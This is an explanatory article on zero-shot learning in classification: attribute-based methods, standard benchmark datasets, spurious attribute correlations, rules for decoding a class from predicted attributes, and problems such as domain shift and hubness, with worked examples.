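# Zero-shot learning as a test of generalisation to classes absent from training

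## What a zero-shot test asks of a classifier

Zero-shot learning is a machine learning problem in which a classifier has to recognise classes for which it had no labelled examples. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into named classes, for instance photographs into species of animal, or network connections into normal traffic and types of attack. Most classifiers learn from training data, which are inputs that people have labelled with the right class. In zero-shot learning, the training data leave out some classes, and the classifier gets a description of each missing class instead. The name is a play on "one-shot learning", in which a classifier gets a single example of each new class.

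To test zero-shot learning, researchers remove a few classes from a fully labelled dataset before training, supply descriptions of those classes, and measure how often the trained classifier correctly names examples of them.

### What the ordinary test leaves out

The ordinary test of a classifier splits labelled data at random, trains the classifier on one part, and measures the share of the other part that it labels correctly. Every class in the test also occurs in training, which *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) calls the closed set assumption. A good score is evidence that the classifier has done more than memorise its training examples, since one that had only memorised photographs of horses would do badly on new ones. But the score does not show how well the classifier would handle classes absent from training, or whether it has learned the intended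 property rather than another that happens to accompany it in the classes tested.

In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) trained detectors for attributes, meaning properties that several classes share, on photographs of 20 everyday kinds of object from the PASCAL VOC 2008 collection. They noted that a wheel detector trained on cars, motorbikes, buses and trains may end up responding to metal, because metal surrounds the wheels in those pictures. Testing the detector on a wooden carriage will expose this mistake, whereas testing it on more photographs of cars and buses will not.

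The team also measured how strongly such attributes are linked. In the labels for the 20 PASCAL classes, "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71. In twelve further classes that the team collected through Yahoo's image search, the correlation was only 0.17. Detectors trained in the usual way on the PASCAL images kept much of the original link, and their outputs on the Yahoo images correlated at 0.56. When the team restricted each detector to image features that separate, for example, cars with a visible wheel from cars without one, the correlation fell to 0.28. They expected no gain from this change when training and test images came from the same 20 classes, because the misleading link holds in both, so the ordinary test alone would have given no reason to prefer the better detector.

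### Seen classes, unseen classes and side information

A test that catches such mistakes needs classes from outside the training data. Seen classes have labelled examples in the training data, while unseen classes have none and appear only at test time, so the two sets are disjoint. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025) still defines the task with disjoint seen and unseen classes and a human-defined list of attribute values for every class.

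The classifier needs that list because nothing in its training connects an unseen class with its name. Suppose a classifier trained on labelled photographs of horses, tigers and pandas has to label photographs of zebras and okapis, and has only the two names as bare labels. If the names are swapped, the training data don't change, so the classifier gives the same answers, and every right answer becomes wrong and vice versa. Averaged over the two ways of assigning the names, it is right half the time, the same as guessing at random.

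A sentence such as "a zebra looks like a horse with black and white stripes" gives the classifier a basis for choosing between labels. The classifier can learn the shape from photographs of horses and the stripes from photographs of tigers, and the sentence describes how the two combine. Side information is anything the classifier receives about a class other than examples of it. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (2019), a survey of learning from small samples, treats it as a requirement, because a learner with no labelled examples of the target class must get its information from another kind of source.

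Early work most often describes classes with a class-attribute matrix, a table with one row per class and one column per attribute. Filling it in once per class takes much less work than labelling every photograph, but it is still a lot of work for a long list of classes. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017), a large comparison of methods, lists less laborious substitutes that researchers have tried: written descriptions, the position of a class in a hierarchy of concepts, and word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word occurs in large bodies of text.

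The side information must also distinguish the classes, whatever its form. The 64 attributes that Farhadi and colleagues collected give some cats and dogs identical descriptions. When they gave a simple classifier the true attribute labels for each object in the PASCAL images, it chose the right class only 74% of the time. Such overlap limits the accuracy of any method that classifies from the attributes alone, however well it predicts them from the images.

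### From an input to a class name

Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, describe a two-stage procedure that is still an easy way to see what a zero-shot classifier does. They illustrate it with a table of animals and five yes-or-no questions: Does it have fur? Does it have a tail? Can it breathe under water? Does it eat meat? Does it move slowly? For a dog, the answers are yes, yes, no, yes and no.

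The first stage uses only seen classes. The procedure replaces each training photograph's class label with the row for that class, so a photograph of a cat is now labelled with the five attribute values for "cat". From these pairs, the classifier learns to predict attribute values from a photograph. It can only learn attributes that vary among the seen classes. If none of them has stripes, for example, it can't learn what stripes look like.

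The second stage compares that list with the rows for the possible classes and outputs the class whose row fits best. A photograph of a dog may yield "furry, has a tail, does not breathe underwater", which could be enough to select "dog" even though no dog appeared in training. A new class can be added by adding a row, without retraining the first stage. Many later methods merge the stages into a compatibility function, a learned score for how well an input matches a class description, and predict the class with the highest score.

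### Tests that resemble it

Several other tests also give a classifier something new, but they differ in what information it has and in what counts as a correct answer.

| Test | Labelled examples of the classes in the test | Descriptions of those classes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Many | Unnecessary | The class name |
| New data from known classes | Many, but from another source | Unnecessary | The class name |
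| Few-shot | A handful per new class | Usually none | The class name |
| Zero-shot | None for the unseen classes | Yes | The class name |
| Open-set | Many for known classes, none for the others | None for the others | The class name, or "unknown" |

Zero-shot learning is not always harder than few-shot learning, although *Generalizing from a Few Examples* defines it as the case where the number of examples falls to zero. Farhadi and colleagues found that they could classify objects from a textual description about as accurately as after training on several examples. Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition*, go further, arguing that a class description is worth far more than one training example. So a zero-shot score depends heavily on how good the descriptions are, while a few-shot score mostly reflects how much the classifier can learn from a small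 sample.

Open-set recognition is easily confused with zero-shot learning, partly because writers on both subjects use the word "unseen". Shown a zebra, an open-set classifier trained on horses, tigers and pandas only has to reject it as none of the three, whereas a zero-shot classifier has to label it "zebra". According to *Integrating Propositional and Relational Label Side Information for Hierarchical Zero-Shot Image Classification* (2019), the open-set approach assumes nothing about how many unknown classes there are or what they may be, but it makes no use of descriptions that might be available. *Learning Adversarial Semantic Embeddings for Zero-Shot Recognition in Open Worlds* (2023) defines a task that combines the two. The test mixes images of unseen classes, which have descriptions, with images of unknown classes, which have neither descriptions nor examples, and the classifier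 must name the unseen classes and reject the unknown ones.

In the classic zero-shot test, every test example comes from an unseen class and the classifier can predict only unseen classes. If those classes were all animals, it would label a photograph of a lorry as an animal. The generalised test, which *Few-Shot Inspired Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) reports alongside the classic one, adds the seen classes to the possible answers.

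Testing a classifier on new data from known classes, such as photographs from another country or camera, changes the inputs but keeps the same labels. A zero-shot test changes both. For example, if zebras were absent from training, their appearance and their name are both new to the classifier. A poor score alone does not show which change caused the errors.

### Origins and standard datasets

The idea of zero-shot learning predates the name. In slides dated August 2006, titled *Generalizing to a zero-data task*, Larochelle, Bengio and Courville asked how a learner could generalise to a task without any training data. In the published version, *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) tried this on two character recognition problems and a ranking problem from drug discovery.

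Palatucci and colleagues introduced the term "zero-shot learning" a year later, in an experiment that used brain scans instead of photographs. An fMRI scanner recorded activity across the brains of nine people as they thought about each of 60 concrete nouns, such as "bear" or "truck". The team tried two kinds of side information: online workers' answers to 218 questions about every word ("can you hold it?"), and counts of how often each word occurs near 5,000 common words in a large text collection. They trained the classifier on 58 words, then gave it a scan for one of the two remaining words and had it choose between them. It chose correctly 80.9% of the time on average with the human answers and 69.7% with the text counts, where guessing gives 50%.

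Results were more mixed with longer lists of candidates. With one word held out and 941 nouns to choose from, the classifier using the human answers picked the exact word in 26 of 540 attempts, compared with less than one expected from guessing. When the candidates were the held-out word and the 59 training words, it was right in 12 of 540 attempts, compared with 9 expected from guessing. The authors attributed the poor result to a bias towards the training words. This is an early example of seen-class bias, the tendency of a classifier to assign examples of unseen classes to seen ones.

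Also in 2009, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling brought the set-up to object recognition in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* and released a dataset for it, Animals with Attributes. They chose its 50 animals to match a table from psychology, compiled by Daniel Osherson and others, of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. The licences on the photographs did not allow redistribution, so Xian and colleagues later assembled a replacement with the same animals and attributes. Its images came from public sources such as Flickr, according to ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that distributes it.

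Five datasets recur in the literature. The figures below come from Xian and colleagues, except the last column, which is one divided by the number of unseen classes.

| Dataset | Contents | Images | Attributes | Seen / unseen classes | Guessing among unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes (AwA1) | Animals, mostly easy to tell apart | 30,475 | 85 | 40 / 10 | 10% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) | The same animals, freely licensed photographs | 37,322 | 85 | 40 / 10 | 10% |
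| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 150 / 50 | 2% |
| SUN | Types of scene, indoor and outdoor | 14,340 | 102 | 645 / 72 | 1.4% |
| aPY | The PASCAL and Yahoo objects of Farhadi and colleagues | 15,339 | 64 | 20 / 12 | 8.3% |

An accuracy of 40% therefore means something quite different on CUB and on AwA2.

### Building a classifier and measuring one

Most early authors wanted zero-shot learning in order to build something. Lampert and colleagues observe that the world has tens of thousands of kinds of object, but labelled image collections exist for very few. Palatucci and colleagues point out that nobody can record brain scans for every word in English. Fu and colleagues describe a video search for Germany's 2014 World Cup celebrations, for which no example could have existed before July 2014. In all these cases, examples are missing or too expensive to collect, and the builder welcomes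 help from any source.

In a zero-shot test, the tester withholds all examples of some classes from training to measure how well what a classifier learned on other classes carries over to them. Suppose zebras are withheld, but the feature extractor, the network that turns photographs into the numbers the classifier works on, learned earlier from a large image collection that included them. This helps someone who needs a zebra recogniser, but it spoils the test, as Xian and colleagues argue, because that earlier learning is part of the training too. With models pretrained on billions of images and captions from the web, it is hard to find a class that is certainly new.

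The tester also decides which classes to withhold. Farhadi and colleagues chose Yahoo classes that resembled the PASCAL ones but broke the usual correlations between attributes. They chose wolves to compare with dogs, and centaurs to compare with people and horses. The same detectors would probably have scored differently on twelve other classes.

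## Learning attributes from the seen classes

A two-stage zero-shot classifier learns what attributes look like from the seen classes alone, so it can label an unseen class correctly only if what it learned also applies to that class.

### Fitting one predictor per attribute

The first step turns every training input into a list of numbers called features. For photographs, the feature extractor is often ResNet-101, which produces 2,048 features for each one. Palatucci and colleagues, who worked with brain scans, began with readings from about 20,000 locations in the brain and kept 500, using a criterion that ignored the class labels.

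Next, each training input gets its class's row of the class-attribute matrix as its label. In AwA2, this gives each photograph 85 attribute values, and the training set has only 40 different labels because there are 40 seen classes.

The last step fits a predictor for every attribute. One common form is logistic regression, which Xian and colleagues used when they re-ran direct attribute prediction, a method from the 2009 work of Lampert and colleagues. It gives the probability that attribute m is present in an input:

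p(aₘ = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wₘ · x + bₘ)))

Here x is the list of features, aₘ is 1 if the input has attribute m and 0 if not, wₘ is a list of weights, one per feature, and bₘ is an offset. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. Training adjusts the weights and offset to make the recorded values of attribute m as probable as possible. With 85 attributes, this produces 85 separate classifiers.

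Ridge regression predicts a number instead of a probability and fits all the attributes at once. Palatucci and colleagues used this form:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀF

X is a table with one row per training input and one column per feature. Each row of F holds the attribute values of the corresponding input's class. Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result, W, has one row per feature, and its column m holds the weights for attribute m. Multiplying a new input's features by W gives its predicted attributes.

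These weights minimise the squared error on the training inputs plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets how strongly the formula favours small weights. The brain-scan experiment needed a positive λ because, with 58 training scans and 500 features, XᵀX has no inverse. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, recommend running the regression from descriptions to features instead, because this reduces one kind of error in the later search for the nearest class.

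Since every input of a class has the same row in F, ridge regression is equivalent to fitting one score for each seen class, then adding up the attribute rows of those classes, each multiplied by its score. Suppose the seen classes are horses, tigers and pandas, and a photograph of a zebra scores 0.6 for horse, 0.3 for tiger and 0.2 for panda. Its predicted value for "hooves" is then 0.6, because only horses have them. For "stripes" it is 0.3, and for "fur", which all three have, it is 1.1. Indirect attribute prediction, another method from the 2009 work of Lampert and colleagues, computes this kind of sum explicitly, using the estimated probability of each seen class as its score.

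Two attributes with the same values in every seen class get identical predictors. If all the seen animals with hooves eat grass and none of the others do, the labels can't distinguish having hooves from eating grass, however many photographs there are.

### Where the attribute values come from

The matrix for Animals with Attributes came ready-made from the psychology table and has 50 × 85 = 4,250 values. Labelling every attribute in each of the original dataset's 30,475 photographs would have required about 2.6 million values. But few subjects have such tables. Fu, Hospedales and colleagues (2015) point out in *Transductive Multi-view Zero-Shot Learning* that attribute lists tend to be specific to one domain, so a new domain needs a new list.

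Crowd workers are the usual alternative. Palatucci and colleagues needed 13,080 answers for their 60 words, each on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Workers need no special training to answer such questions, but somebody has to write good ones. The team chose theirs to fit conjectures from psychology about how the brain encodes meaning. For bird species, workers may also need to know what a crown or a wing bar is. Even there, Xian and colleagues mention work in which novices' detailed descriptions improved on experts' attributes.

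Word vectors need no annotation. Fu and colleagues computed theirs from all of English Wikipedia, 2.9 billion words at the time, and could then look up any class name. But the columns of a word vector have no names, so nobody can check a predicted value against a photograph. Word vectors also reflect how people use a word, and only indirectly what the thing looks like. Text statistics did worse than human answers in the brain-scan experiment. Similarly, for recognising actions in video, Kim, Jones and colleagues (2019) report in *DASZL* that manual attributes consistently beat word vectors when the method is otherwise the same.

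Language models can now write the attributes, or a whole description, from the class name alone. This takes almost no effort, and people can read the result, unlike word vectors. However, the model may list properties that are true of a species but rarely visible in a photograph, and it is most likely to be wrong about obscure classes, which take expert knowledge to check. Its training text usually covers the unseen classes too. This is legitimate, since side information is supposed to describe them, but a higher score may then come from a better description rather than better attribute predictors. A comparison between two classifiers is therefore fair only if both get the same text.

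### One row for every image of a class

Attribute values can be binary or continuous. The Animals with Attributes matrix has numeric values, but logistic regression needs yes-or-no labels, so researchers use a threshold to convert them. If the threshold for "furry" is 50, an animal with a value of 48 is labelled not furry, the same as a dolphin. Ridge regression can use the numbers directly, which preserves differences in degree between classes. But the numbers measure how strongly people associate a property with an animal, which may differ from how often the property is visible in photographs.

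Both kinds make the simplifying assumption that every image of a class has the same attributes. Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZeroDiff++* that all foxes in AwA2 are labelled "red" and "white", including the white foxes. In video, this assumption can make two classes indistinguishable. Kim and colleagues note that "person entering a vehicle" and "person exiting a vehicle" both contain a person and a vehicle, and differ only in the order in which the person appears or disappears.

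The resulting errors make a "yes" in the matrix much less reliable than a "no". *Attribute Prediction as Multiple Instance Learning* (Marcos, Potze and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a seabird, the red-legged kittiwake. A photograph of one may not show red legs, because the bird may be sitting on them, but it almost certainly won't show yellow legs. Marcos and colleagues therefore train with a strict penalty for predicting an attribute that the class lacks and a lenient one for missing an attribute that the class has. Up to about 10% of the "no" entries are still wrong because of the threshold used to turn numbers into yes or no.

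### When an attribute looks different in a new class

Whatever the labels, the first stage assumes that a predictor fitted on the seen classes stays correct on the unseen ones. Fu and colleagues showed how this can fail with an example from Animals with Attributes. Zebras are among the 40 seen classes and pigs among the 10 unseen ones, and the matrix lists a tail for both. A zebra's tail is long and tufted, while a pig's is short and often curly. A predictor that learned "has a tail" from zebras and similar animals may fail to detect a pig's tail.

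The team called this the projection domain shift problem, where a projection is the function that turns features into attribute values. They plotted the predicted attributes of zebra and pig photographs in two dimensions, along with each animal's row from the matrix. The zebra photographs lay around the zebra row, but the pig photographs lay far from the pig row. Reducing 85 dimensions to two distorts distances, so the plot illustrates the shift but is a poor measure of its size. Differences in appearance are also only one possible cause, because the predictors may have learned something other than tails.

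To reduce the shift, Fu and colleagues used unlabelled photographs of the unseen classes. They looked for a common space in which each photograph's features, predicted attributes and predicted word vector agreed as closely as possible, and in that space the pig photographs lay much closer to the pig row. Using these photographs changes what a test measures, because the classifier has adapted to the animals that the tester meant to withhold, though it may be a sensible way to build a classifier for pigs. *Learning Robust Visual-semantic Mapping for Zero-shot Learning* (2021) similarly objects that such methods don't fully comply with the zero-shot setting, and describes domain shift as still an open problem.

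### When a predictor learns something else

A predictor can also be accurate on the seen classes for the wrong reason, like the wheel detector that responds to metal. In *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, Jayaraman and Grauman (2014) ask how anyone could learn "furry" and "brown" separately from pictures of furry brown bears. Labels for each photograph would help only if some photographs showed one property without the other.

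The Animals with Attributes matrix includes attributes that photographs do not show, such as "smelly" and "timid". A predictor for "smelly" can only learn what the seen animals that people consider smelly look like, and then detect a similar appearance in new ones.

Attributes that appear close together in an image also cause problems. In *Dual Relation Mining Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied models that first pick out the part of the image relevant to each attribute. For a bird with a black forehead and a black crown, their model used nearly the same patch for "black forehead", "black crown" and "red crown", although the bird had no red crown. Features taken from one patch are hard to tell apart, so the predictions for the three attributes can become entangled.

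Accuracy on the unseen classes falls both when an attribute looks different in them, as a tail might on a pig, and when the predictor never learned the attribute. The errors can help to distinguish the two cases. If a "wheel" predictor gives positive results for metal objects without wheels, such as kettles, this suggests that it learned to detect metal. If it correctly rejects kettles but misses the wheels of a wooden carriage, it probably learned wheels, but only wheels of a certain appearance. This check works only if the unseen classes include objects that have the correlated property (here, metal) without the attribute.

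### What unreliable predictors cost

In 2014, Jayaraman and Grauman measured how much a classifier gains from accounting for its predictors' errors. They fitted one predictor per attribute, as Lampert and colleagues had done, and used a fifth of the attribute-labelled photographs to estimate how often each predictor failed to detect its attribute or detected it where it was absent. They then built decision trees from these error rates and the matrix rows of the unseen classes. Each tree reaches a class through a series of yes-or-no questions about attributes. If the "grey" predictor fired on only 60% of grey things, for example, the tree sent 60% of the "elephant" class down the "grey" branch and the rest down the other. The trees therefore relied on attributes that the predictors usually got right.

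The table shows the percentage of photographs of unseen classes that each method classified correctly. The SUN figures are based on ten test classes drawn at random instead of the usual 72.

| Method | AwA1 | aPY | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct attribute prediction | 40.5 | 18.1 | 52.5 |
| Trees that assume perfect predictors | 36.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Trees with error rates from seen classes | 43.0 | 26.0 | 56.2 |
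| Trees with error rates from unseen classes | 54.2 | 33.5 | 66.7 |

The last row breaks the rules of a zero-shot test, because it uses labelled photographs of the unseen classes to estimate the error rates. Jayaraman and Grauman included it as an upper bound. The attribute predictors are the same as in the row above, so the gain of 7 to 11 points comes entirely from more accurate error rates for the unseen classes. Error rates on the seen classes were therefore a poor guide to those on the unseen classes. They tried to improve the estimates by concentrating on the seen classes whose rows most resembled those of the unseen classes, but this made almost no difference.

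The fourth row also includes a correction for attributes that a class has but a photograph doesn't show, such as a person's hands. The correction added about one point on AwA1 and aPY and nothing on SUN. Most SUN attributes, such as whether a mountain can be climbed, describe the whole scene and don't depend on how the photograph is framed.

These accuracies come from hand-designed image features, such as colour histograms, and current methods score far higher. But with better features, it is still hard to estimate errors on classes without labelled examples.

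### False links in recent models

Many recent methods train a generator and a critic instead of separate attribute predictors. The generator produces artificial features for a class from its attributes, and the critic scores how genuine features look for the given attributes. The generator then produces features for the unseen classes, and an ordinary classifier trains on them as if they came from real photographs. The generator and critic learn the link between attributes and appearance, and they can learn it wrongly, just as attribute predictors can.

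Ye and colleagues measure this with two gaps in the critic's scores. The first is the score of real training photographs minus the score of other real photographs of the same seen classes. Since all of these photographs are real, a large gap means that the critic has partly memorised its training examples. The second is the same training score minus the score of real photographs of unseen classes, paired with their own attributes. Subtracting the first gap from the second leaves the drop in score from new photographs of seen classes to photographs of unseen ones. This drop is closer to what a zero-shot test is meant to measure, since memorisation alone would not cause it.

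Ye and colleagues computed the gaps for f-VAEGAN, a generative model from 2019. Both gaps kept growing during training and were larger when the model trained on fewer photographs. The team concludes that the model learned spurious links and that scarce data makes them worse. They also compared accuracy in the classic zero-shot test after training on all, 30% and 10% of the photographs of the seen classes.

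| Model | AwA2: all / 30% / 10% | SUN: all / 30% / 10% |
|---|---|---|
| f-CLSWGAN (2018) | 75.9 / 68.9 / 54.0 | 75.5 / 73.4 / 66.9 |
| f-VAEGAN (2019) | 75.8 / 81.2 / 73.1 | 75.4 / 72.0 / 58.4 |
| ZeroDiff (2025) | 87.3 / 84.9 / 83.3 | 77.3 / 75.4 / 68.1 |
| ZeroDiff++ (2026) | 93.5 / 92.8 / 93.8 | 80.2 / 77.9 / 75.0 |

Most of the numbers fall as the data shrink, which fits the conclusion. But f-VAEGAN did better on AwA2 with 30% of the photographs than with all of them, although its gaps were larger. So the gaps are a warning sign and can't replace measuring accuracy. They are also hard to compare across training sets, because each set produces a critic with its own scale.

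ZeroDiff++ loses little accuracy when data are scarce, partly because it uses unlabelled test photographs of the unseen classes. It predicts their classes, adjusts the generator to reproduce their features, and builds new artificial features from partly blurred copies of the real ones. On AwA2, with the rest of the model unchanged, these steps raised accuracy from 86.4% to 91.8%. Only the lower figure is comparable with methods that had no access to the test photographs.

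### Testing the predictors on their own

A low score for class names may come from errors in the attribute predictors or in the later choice of class. The tester can find out which by scoring the predictors separately, on new photographs of the seen classes and on photographs of the unseen ones.

If the predictors do well on the seen classes and badly on the unseen ones, what they learned did not transfer to the new classes. If they do badly on both, the features probably don't capture the attributes, or the labels are too noisy. If they do well on both and the class names are still wrong, the problem is in the second stage or in the matrix, where two classes may have nearly the same row. The predictors may also be good on average but bad at the few attributes that separate the classes in question. As Xian and colleagues observe, the first stage learns to predict attributes, although the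 final task is to name classes.

Accuracy is a poor measure of attribute prediction. If 5% of the photographs show an attribute, a predictor that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. The area under the ROC curve is a better measure. It is the probability that the predictor gives a higher value to a random photograph with the attribute than to a random one without it. Guessing scores 50%, however rare the attribute is.

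Another reason Marcos and colleagues test attribute prediction on unseen classes is that a network can correctly predict a seen species' attributes without detecting them. If it recognises a red-legged kittiwake by its wings and head, it can output "red legs" without using the legs. This shortcut doesn't work for a species that was absent from training.

Palatucci and colleagues compared predicted and actual answers for "bear" and "dog" after training on the other 58 words. The predictors got many shared properties right, such as being an animal, and some that separate the two, such as whether people see one daily. The classifier often did worst on held-out words for furniture, other man-made items and insects, so an average over all words would not have shown where it failed.

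When few classes are unseen, the score for a single attribute is unreliable. AwA2 has ten unseen classes, and if only one of them has a given attribute, the score depends on that one animal. If all ten have it, the matrix gives no negative examples and the tester can't compute a score. Labels for individual photographs ease this problem, but they are expensive.

Class accuracy is not a reliable substitute for measuring attribute predictions directly, because it can be higher with worse attribute predictors. Marcos and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lampert and co-authors, in which direct attribute prediction did worse when its predictors were trained on labels for each photograph than when they were trained on each class's row of attributes, although the labels for each photograph were of higher quality. A likely reason is that an accurate predictor reports no red legs when a kittiwake's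 legs are hidden, which lowers the match with the kittiwake's row. Marcos and colleagues propose a variant that counts only the attributes a class should lack, and found that its class accuracy closely followed the quality of the attribute predictions.

None of these checks works for every method. Marcos and colleagues note that models optimised directly for class accuracy tend to predict attributes poorly, and that generative models output no attribute values to check.

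## Inferring an unseen class from its description

The attributes a classifier predicts for a photograph rarely match any class description exactly, so it needs a rule for choosing the class that fits best. These rules differ in how easily one wrongly predicted attribute leads to the wrong class, and in how early the classifier needs the descriptions of the unseen classes.

### Multiplying attribute probabilities

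Direct attribute prediction treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together. Xian and colleagues write the rule as:

f(x) = argmax over c of ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here x is the photograph, c runs over the unseen classes, and aₘᶜ is the matrix's yes-or-no value for attribute m in class c. The top of the fraction is the attribute predictor's probability that the photograph has this value. The bottom, called the prior, is the share of seen classes that have it. The sign ∏ multiplies these fractions over all attributes, and argmax picks the class with the largest product.

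Suppose three attribute predictors give a photograph 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.05 for aquatic. A class that lacks an attribute gets one minus the predicted value for it. If each attribute occurs in half of the seen classes, the priors are equal and don't affect how the classes rank, so the table leaves them out.

| Class | Stripes | Hooves | Aquatic | Product | Product if "hooves" drops to 0.1 |
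|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes: 0.9 | yes: 0.8 | no: 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.086 |
| Tiger | yes: 0.9 | no: 0.2 | no: 0.95 | 0.171 | 0.770 |
| Dolphin | no: 0.1 | no: 0.2 | yes: 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The classifier labels the animal "zebra". If long grass hides the animal's feet and the predicted value for hooves drops to 0.1, the label changes to "tiger", although the other two predictions are as good as before. Zebras and tigers differ in only one of the three attributes, so one error is enough to confuse them. Palatucci and colleagues derived a bound on how many attribute errors the classifier can make and still identify a class, given how close that class is to its neighbours.

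Unequal priors can also change the answer. Suppose the value for hooves is 0.4. With equal priors, the tiger scores higher than the zebra, 0.513 to 0.342. But if only a fifth of the seen classes have hooves, the rule divides the zebra's product by 0.2 and the tiger's by 0.8, and the zebra scores higher, 1.71 to 0.64. A value of 0.4 is then evidence for hooves, because it is twice what one would expect for a random photograph.

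Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the attributes are independent, and they seldom are. If "eats grass" has the same values as "hooves" in every seen class, and so gets an identical predictor, adding it to the first example raises the zebra's lead over the tiger from 4:1 to 16:1 with no new evidence. A single overconfident predictor can also rule out the right class. If "hooves" comes out at 0.001, the zebra's product can't exceed 0.001, however high the other probabilities are. The decision trees of Jayaraman and Grauman avoid some of this by relying on the attributes with the lowest error rates.

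### Going through the seen classes

Indirect attribute prediction uses the same product but gets its attribute probabilities from an ordinary classifier for the seen classes:

p(aₘ | x) = Σₖ p(aₘ | yₖ) p(yₖ | x)

This is the sum from the previous section, with the estimated probability of each seen class yₖ as its score. The factor p(aₘ | yₖ) is 1 if that class has attribute m and 0 if not. Suppose the seen classes are again horses, tigers and pandas, and a photograph of a zebra gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Hooves then get 0.6 and stripes 0.3. If the candidates are zebra and donkey, the zebra's product is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the donkey's is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 because it needs hooves and no stripes. Dividing by the priors brings the scores proportionally closer, to 1.62 and 1.89, but the donkey still scores higher.

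In indirect prediction, the probabilities of the seen classes must add up to 1, so if no seen class has both stripes and hooves, a higher probability for one attribute leaves less for the other. Direct prediction has no such limit, because each attribute has its own predictor. The limit matters less when there are many seen classes, because it is more likely that some of them have both attributes.

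ConSE, a related method, uses word vectors instead of attributes. It takes the most probable seen classes, averages their word vectors weighted by probability, and picks the class name whose vector is closest to the average. It therefore works for any class that has a word vector.

### Choosing the nearest description

Nearest-neighbour matching treats the predicted attributes and each row of the matrix as points, and chooses the row closest to the prediction. For the predictions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the squared distance is 0.05 to the zebra's row (1, 1, 0), 0.65 to the tiger's and 2.35 to the dolphin's. If the hooves are hidden, the distances to the zebra's and tiger's rows become 0.82 and 0.02, so this rule, like the product, misclassifies the photograph.

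The product and distance rules treat large errors differently. A predicted value of 0.001 for hooves divides the zebra's product by hundreds but adds only about 1 to its squared distance. With 85 attributes, the others can outweigh that error in the distance. Distances can also use graded values, such as how strongly people associate fur with an animal, whereas the product needs yes-or-no values.

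Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Zero-Shot Learning posed as a Missing Data Problem* that the rule implicitly assumes the examples of each class spread equally in all directions around a centre. It therefore treats an error of 0.3 in colour as seriously as an error of 0.3 in body shape, even if colour varies a lot within a species and body shape hardly at all.

### Decoding words from brain scans

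The brain-scan experiment by Palatucci and colleagues used this rule, and its results depend heavily on the list of candidates. The 60 words came from 12 categories of five words each. Each of the nine participants saw a word with a small line drawing of the object and thought about the object's properties for several seconds while the scanner ran. The team averaged six scans per word into one.

In the easiest test, the classifier chose between two held-out words. Repeating this for all 1,770 pairs gave 3,540 choices per participant. Accuracy averaged 80.9% with the human ratings (ranging from 71.9% to 90.3% across participants) and 69.7% with the text counts (56.2% to 79.6%). It was higher with the ratings for all nine participants.

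Only 120 of the 1,770 pairs consist of two words from the same category. A classifier that could always tell words from different categories apart, but had to guess between words from the same category, such as "bear" and "dog", would therefore score almost 97%. So an average of 80.9% shows that the predicted features carry over to new words, but not that they are precise enough to identify a word.

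With all 60 words as candidates, the held-out word ranked first in 12 of 540 trials, compared with 9 expected from guessing. Guessing would give 12 or more about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of any ability.

With 941 candidates, the right word came first 26 times with the human ratings and 22 times with the counts. A longer list should be harder, but this one contained few of the training words, towards which the predictions lean, and that probably explains the result. For the participant with the best scores, the five words nearest to the prediction for "bear" were bear, fox, wolf, yak and gorilla. Dog, cat and cow, which were all in training, were not among them. The near misses were also sensible. For example, "celery" came fifth, behind beet, artichoke, grape and cabbage. With the human ratings, the right word ranked above more than 90% of the list in at least half of each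 participant's trials.

### Descriptions that attract too many inputs

Nearest-neighbour matching can also fail through hubness, where some descriptions, called hubs, are close to almost everything. Suppose a test has ten unseen classes with 100 photographs each, and one class's description is the nearest for 550 photographs while the other nine are the nearest for 50 each. Only 100 of the hub's 550 photographs can belong to its class, so at most 550 of the 1,000 answers can be right, even if all the other matches are correct.

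Zhang, Xiang and Gong (2016), in *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning*, measure hubness by the skewness of these counts:

skewness = (1/l) Σᵢ (Nₖ(i) − μ)³ / σ³

Nₖ(i) is the number of test inputs that have class i among their k nearest classes, l is the number of classes, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. The skewness is 2.67 in the example, where k = 1, and would be zero if the counts were symmetric around their mean. Counting how often the classifier predicts each class is an easy check for any tester.

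*Mitigating the Hubness Problem for Zero-Shot Learning of 3D Objects* (2019) gives two causes of hubness. Hubs are common wherever points have many dimensions, and ridge regression makes the problem worse by favouring small weights, which shrink its predictions towards the origin. Rows near the origin then become the nearest neighbours of too many inputs.

For example, suppose the descriptions are one-dimensional, with class A at 1 and class B at 4, and the regression always predicts half the correct value. For a photograph of A it predicts 0.5, which is closest to A. But for a photograph of B it predicts 2, which is also closer to A, so the classifier never predicts B.

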